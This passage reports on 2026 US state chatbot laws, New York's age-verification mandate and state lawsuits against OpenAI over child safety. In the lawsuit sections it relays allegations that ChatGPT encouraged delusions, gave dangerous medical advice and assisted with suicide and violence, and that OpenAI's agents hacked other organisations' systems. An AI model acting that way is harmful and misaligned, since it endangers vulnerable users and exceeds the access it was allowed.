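States have continued to pass chatbot laws since OpenAI introduced its age prediction system in January 2026. California's first law on companion chatbots took effect that month, and Washington and Oregon passed laws in March. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that the two later laws also cover design features that keep people talking. By September twelve states had such laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Three were in force and nine were due to start in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for users in crisis, and add protections for minors. In September California also added limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and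 banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

Protections for minors are of little use if a company doesn't know which users are minors, so these laws increase the demand for age checks. New York has made such checks compulsory for providers covered by a new law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that from 1 January 2027 these providers must use several methods of establishing age, including at least one that doesn't rely on a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards. Predicting age from behaviour might count as one method, but presumably wouldn't be enough alone. The law therefore gives the technical fix legal backing, as Texas did with age checks on pornographic sites.

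### The attorneys general's lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent and of not doing enough to find out which users were children.

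The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want to restrict the company's work on models that can improve themselves. That demand goes well beyond child safety and reflects separate allegations that OpenAI's agents hacked into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as conceding that "no system can be perfect" and reports that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI had responded similarly when Florida sued in June. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company cited its age prediction tool and its practice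 of applying the stricter settings when unsure of a user's age.

The reply may be more convincing for the current product than for earlier versions. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when ChatGPT for Teens launched. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer, and the October test results give them some support.

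The suits rely mainly on general consumer protection law, so the states do not need a chatbot statute, and a company's description of its own safeguards can become evidence against it. Regulators had not used the same kind of law against false P3P codes. Texas has since sued OpenAI over its safety marketing (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*), and Oregon sued in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI's claims about its protections were deceptive.
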